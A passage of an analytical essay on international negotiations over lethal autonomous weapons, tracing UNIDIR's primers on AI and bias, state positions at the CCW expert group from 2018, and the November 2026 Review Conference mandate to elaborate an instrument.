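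The primer also raised questions for governments. Who is accountable when a machine takes over a person's task? How should designers write rules for decisions that people had left to judgement, such as whether a car may break the speed limit to keep up with traffic? And how can anyone test a system for war, where the enemy is trying to surprise it?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology, thought the primer's emphasis was wrong. In *Unpriming the pump*, published the day before the April GGE session, Suchman (2018) objected that the primer opened with rapid progress in games, which have clear goals and tightly limited settings. She thought the limits of AI were more relevant to the talks. She also noted that UNIDIR had singled out Paul Scharre of CNAS for thanks, and suspected that the think tank's views were well represented. Her criticism of the emphasis is partly fair.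 The primer says on its first page that the methods behind the Go program need a clear goal and a constrained environment, but its strongest warnings about war come at the end, where a busy delegate might miss them.

Its description of AI is now out of date, because AI is no longer confined to one task at a time. General-purpose models can translate, write software and solve problems in many fields. Military use has also advanced. A United Nations report for the General Assembly session that opened in 2025 said that some states had already tested or fielded swarms, uncrewed systems that navigate by themselves, and AI-enabled cyber systems for attack and defence. The news agency IPS (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 of "increasingly autonomous new weaponry, including drones".

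UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* came out days before the GGE met again in August 2018. One of its aims was to counter the "narrative" that technology is neutral. It defines bias as any deviation from a standard, whether harmful or not, so removing one bias can create another. A bank's software may predict accurately who will default on a loan but break the law if it uses race to do so. The primer describes five sources of bias:

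- **Training data.** The data may not match the place of use. Even a difference in soil could impair a weapon's ability to perceive its surroundings.
- **Focus.** The system may use information that the law or morality says it should ignore.
- **Processing.** The algorithm has assumptions built into it, sometimes on purpose to correct for another bias.
- **Change of setting.** Commanders may use a weapon meant for open country in a crowded city.
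- **Misinterpretation.** A commander may think a system sorts ships into friends and enemies when it only checks whether they have crossed a line. It would then fire on friendly ships inside the line and ignore hostile ones just outside.

Developers, buyers, regulators, testers and the people who use the weapon share responsibility for dealing with bias. UNIDIR left delegates with four questions. If states chose regulation over a ban, which organisations could offer guidance on bias? How could anyone be confident that a country had dealt with bias when it develops its weapons in secret? Would corrections for bias still work if a weapon lost contact with its operators? How would commanders' training have to change? By September 2024, the GGE's draft text mentioned biased data and over-reliance on machines, as Colijn and Podar (2024) noted in *The issue of bias*.

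### Could autonomy reduce harm?

Supporters of autonomy argue that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that autonomous systems might make better decisions than soldiers about the use of force, partly because they would be less emotional. Before the April 2018 session, the United States submitted a working paper on humanitarian benefits in which, according to Suchman, it promised more accurate targeting and fewer unintended civilian casualties. States have continued to make this case, and the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarises their views on both potential benefits and concerns.

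UNIDIR did not deny that this was possible. In its safety paper, it conceded that handing control to machines can sometimes help people manage dangerous technology, and in its AI primer it stated that computers had become more reliable than people at recognising images. It made its most pointed reply in the bias primer, where it compared the hopes for fairer weapons with earlier hopes for software that helps decide which prisoners to release. That software was supposed to remove the prejudices of judges and parole boards. But it learned from police records, which reflected whom the police had chosen to watch, and it predicted who would be arrested again, not who would commit another crime. UNIDIR reported that two prisoners who differed in little but race could receive scores at opposite ends of the scale.

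The comparison fits weapons that identify fighters by their behaviour better than weapons that recognise tanks. Engineers can check whether a weapon has correctly recognised a tank, but it is much harder to check whether a person it identified as a fighter really is one. The records that such a weapon was trained on could well contain the same kind of error as the police data.

The campaign group Reaching Critical Will goes further in its *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*, dismissing the claimed benefits as assertions for which there is no evidence so far. But UNIDIR had no figures for accidents with autonomous weapons either, and did not compare such accidents with soldiers' mistakes. Both sides could be right, because a weapon might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do in most attacks and still cause a disaster on the rare occasion when every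 copy makes the same mistake at once. A good average in tests would not rule out such a disaster.

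## What did states and campaigners argue in 2018, and what has changed since?

Nearly every government that spoke at the GGE in April 2018 wanted people to keep control over the use of force, but they disagreed about whether this required new law. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 26 states in favour of a ban by the end of the session, up from 22 before it. By late May the campaign counted at least 32 that wanted new law of some kind. About two dozen others, mostly European, saw no need for new law yet. Five states (France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) rejected any move to negotiate it. These are the campaign's tallies, and counting China among the 26 was generous.

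### A treaty ban

Fourteen of the 26 were Latin American, six were African, and only Austria and the Holy See were European. Larger groups made similar demands. The African Group wanted to ban weapons "not under human control", and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, asked for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Wareham invited the members of these groups to make the same demands individually, since a group statement is weak evidence of what each member will support. In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control over a weapon's critical functions.

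The campaign described the weapons as systems that identify, select and apply force to targets without meaningful human control, which in UNIDIR's terms is a human-centred definition. Its main argument for a ban was that a machine should not decide to kill, and that nobody could properly answer for the killing if it did. Critics could object that states did not yet agree on which weapons they would be banning. Wareham answered that states could best settle their differences over human control while negotiating the treaty. But this assumes that the countries building the weapons want the negotiations to succeed, and under the consensus rule any of the five objectors could stop the talks from starting.

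### China's ban on use

On the last day of the April session, China said for the first time that it wanted a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the campaign asked for details, the Chinese delegation said the ban would not cover developing or producing them.

China's definition narrowed the offer further. In its working paper for the session, China listed five basic characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the whole process, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, any weapon that people can stop after it starts is exempt. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would have added little.

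The best argument for China's approach is that military powers might accept a narrow ban when they would refuse a broad one. The 1925 Geneva Protocol also set a precedent for banning use alone. It prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making them, and a full ban followed in 1993. Supporters of a wider treaty could fairly reply that the full ban took another 68 years.

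### A political declaration

France and Germany, which regarded fully autonomous weapons as a future possibility, proposed a political declaration. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), it would have set out principles such as human control over the use of force and human accountability. It would also have included some transparency and a review of the technology. A declaration was attractive because states could agree on it sooner than on a treaty, and more of them might join.

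A declaration is not legally binding, however, and the campaign had urged states to resist any measure short of a binding instrument. It had reason to be suspicious, because France was offering the declaration while refusing to negotiate new law. Supporters could answer that a declaration might be a first step, and the GGE acknowledged in August that the options before it were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". The CCW never adopted a declaration.

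### Existing law

The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom held that humanitarian law already covered these weapons, but they did not all describe the technology the same way. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for a future machine able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, so no existing weapon qualified. The United States was more interested in present technology. In a paper for the August session, it argued that the main task was to make sure machines carried out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that a focus on "control" could obscure this. It also expected better targeting to spare civilians.

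The strongest objection is that the law does not specify how much human involvement an attack needs. Each government decides this for itself, usually in secret, when it reviews a new weapon. In response, some delegations proposed sharing information and good practice on these reviews. That would help governments that wanted to do reviews well but lacked experience, but it would do much less to restrain a government that wanted a weapon approved. The United States and Israel have also never joined the treaty that requires reviews, though the United States conducts them under its own policy.

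In 2018 the ICRC asked states to work out what human control was required by law and ethics and to limit autonomy accordingly, without yet calling for a treaty. Some governments feared that its broad definition of autonomous weapons would cast doubt on weapons they already had. The ICRC could reply that it was describing the weapons the definition covered, not condemning them all. In 2021 it recommended binding rules, including bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

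### The "possible guiding principles"

At the end of August 2018 the GGE adopted a report containing ten "possible guiding principles". States affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that governments must determine whether new weapons are lawful. They also affirmed that governments should assess risks, including hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

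Under other principles, states should consider how the technology might help armed forces obey the law, which suited the United States, and should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy, which suited countries worried about losing access to civilian technology. They should also not "anthropomorphize" the machines. The last principle named the CCW as an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

None of the ten contains the phrase "meaningful human control". Elsewhere in the report, states agreed that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation if the law made this necessary, but only "to the extent possible or feasible", so a government could accept this wording without changing any of its weapons.

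The group left the main questions open. Some delegations considered a working definition essential, and others did not want the lack of one to hold up progress. The delegations still had to agree on the extent and quality of human involvement, and they did not choose among a treaty, a declaration, practical measures under existing law, and no further legal measures.

The organisation Article 36 criticised such principles for narrowing the discussion. The text gives some support to this view, since most of the principles start from humanitarian law and the management of weapons. They would be of little use to a delegation that objected to machines killing people even when the killing was lawful.

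The principles gave states that disagreed about a treaty a shared starting point. In particular, all of them had accepted that accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2019 they added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. But it required only that this interaction ensure compliance with existing law, which the opponents of a treaty already wanted.

### The rolling text

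In 2023 the CCW's members told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected these elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries, which considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

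One of the hardest disputes was over the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Pentagon's policy uses "judgment", while campaigners and many governments preferred "control". The difference matters in practice because a commander might exercise judgment once, when launching a weapon, but control suggests a continuing ability to direct or stop it. The draft included both words, so each side could keep the one it preferred, and "context-appropriate" left the amount of either to be decided case by case. The compromise was under strain by October 2026, when the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* that wording on human control and protection had dropped out of the UN's proposed rules after three years of discussion.

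The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, with resulting loss of life.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Aurel Sari (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), called the report a diplomatic breakthrough but the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon did not need to work. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording meant much the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubted this. In a network of sensors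 and computers, different parts may find, confirm and attack a target on different occasions, so nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon. And because the description depends on what a system can do, equipment that merely could contribute to an attack may count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

The description also keeps a limit that UNIDIR warned about in 2014, when it advised against the label "lethal". Read literally, the description excludes a machine that destroys only unoccupied vehicles, although such a machine could still start an arms race.

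### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference was due to make the next decision when it met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Løvold (2026) described two plans for it in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

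Support for binding rules was also broad in Geneva. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted them soon, despite opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, forcing some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates continued informally. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Imogen Foulkes (2026) of the American broadcaster NPR.

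Delegations spent the last two days arguing over a few words. Løvold (2026), who strongly favours a treaty, traces the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. It was changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with no such presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

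On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it will be binding. A group of experts will report in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays two EU diplomats' account that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted such rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

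The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, considered the deal a significant achievement. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, because states now have an instrument to draft, which they did not have in 2018, but any of them can still keep it from becoming law.

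The positions of the main participants had moved unevenly over the eight years.

| Participant | 2018 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Rejected negotiations on new law | Proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Russia | Rejected negotiations on new law | Refused the word "negotiate" |
| United Kingdom, Israel | Rejected negotiations on new law | Resisted binding rules |
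| France | Rejected negotiations on new law; proposed a declaration | Proposed a "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | Proposed a declaration | Backed an "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
| Austria, Brazil | Wanted a ban and a treaty mandate | Wanted binding rules, then accepted less |
| ICRC | Asked states to agree limits on autonomy | Asked for binding rules within a year |

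France moved furthest among the governments that had opposed new law in 2018. Its hybrid document and Germany's "international instrument" still sought a middle course between a treaty and doing nothing, like the two countries' earlier declaration.

### How far did UNIDIR's diagnosis hold?

UNIDIR had argued that delegations talked past each other because they used the same words with different worries in mind. This explains the trouble over definitions fairly well. In 2018 states could not agree on whether they needed a definition. Eight years later they had a common description based on what a weapon does and what its operator does not do. China did not block this description, although it is much broader than China's 2018 definition and can include weapons that someone could switch off and weapons that never learn.

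However, some of that progress came from choosing looser words, and Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in later negotiations. Similarly, almost everyone endorsed human control in 2018, and debate moved on to how much was needed, when, and whether "judgment" would do instead.

Clearer concepts did much less to settle the dispute over binding rules. Everyone at the Geneva talks understood the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" when Russia refused them. Løvold reported that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the obstacle was a decision in Moscow that a better explanation of autonomy would not have changed.

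The moral disagreement also continued. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Foulkes that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions was a basic ethical problem that better technology could not fix. UNIDIR had recognised in 2015 that legal and technical work would not settle such questions.

### Did delegations use UNIDIR's papers?

UNIDIR had access to the delegations in 2018, but showing that anyone used its papers is much harder. In the conclusions of the 2018 report, states welcomed efforts by industry, scientists, academics and "other organizations" to develop a common vocabulary but did not name UNIDIR. None of the nine experts on the year's two panels represented the institute.

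By the end of 2017, UNIDIR had made three of the points that states agreed on in their 2018 conclusions: that technical characteristics alone might not be enough to define the weapons, that different functions of a weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, and that a definition should not prejudge policy. But delegates could have picked up these ideas elsewhere, because the ICRC also defined the weapons by their functions and Article 36 had been drawing attention to human control for years.

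In his summary of the April session, the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, sorted the ways of defining the weapons into four approaches, while UNIDIR had three. One looked at the functions and decisions that people hand over to machines, much as UNIDIR's task approach did. Two others sorted characteristics, one by setting aside irrelevant ones and the other by testing a master list. The fourth looked at the consequences of using the weapons. A working paper citing UNIDIR, or a diplomat's account of relying on one of its primers, would be better evidence of influence than these resemblances, but neither has come to light.
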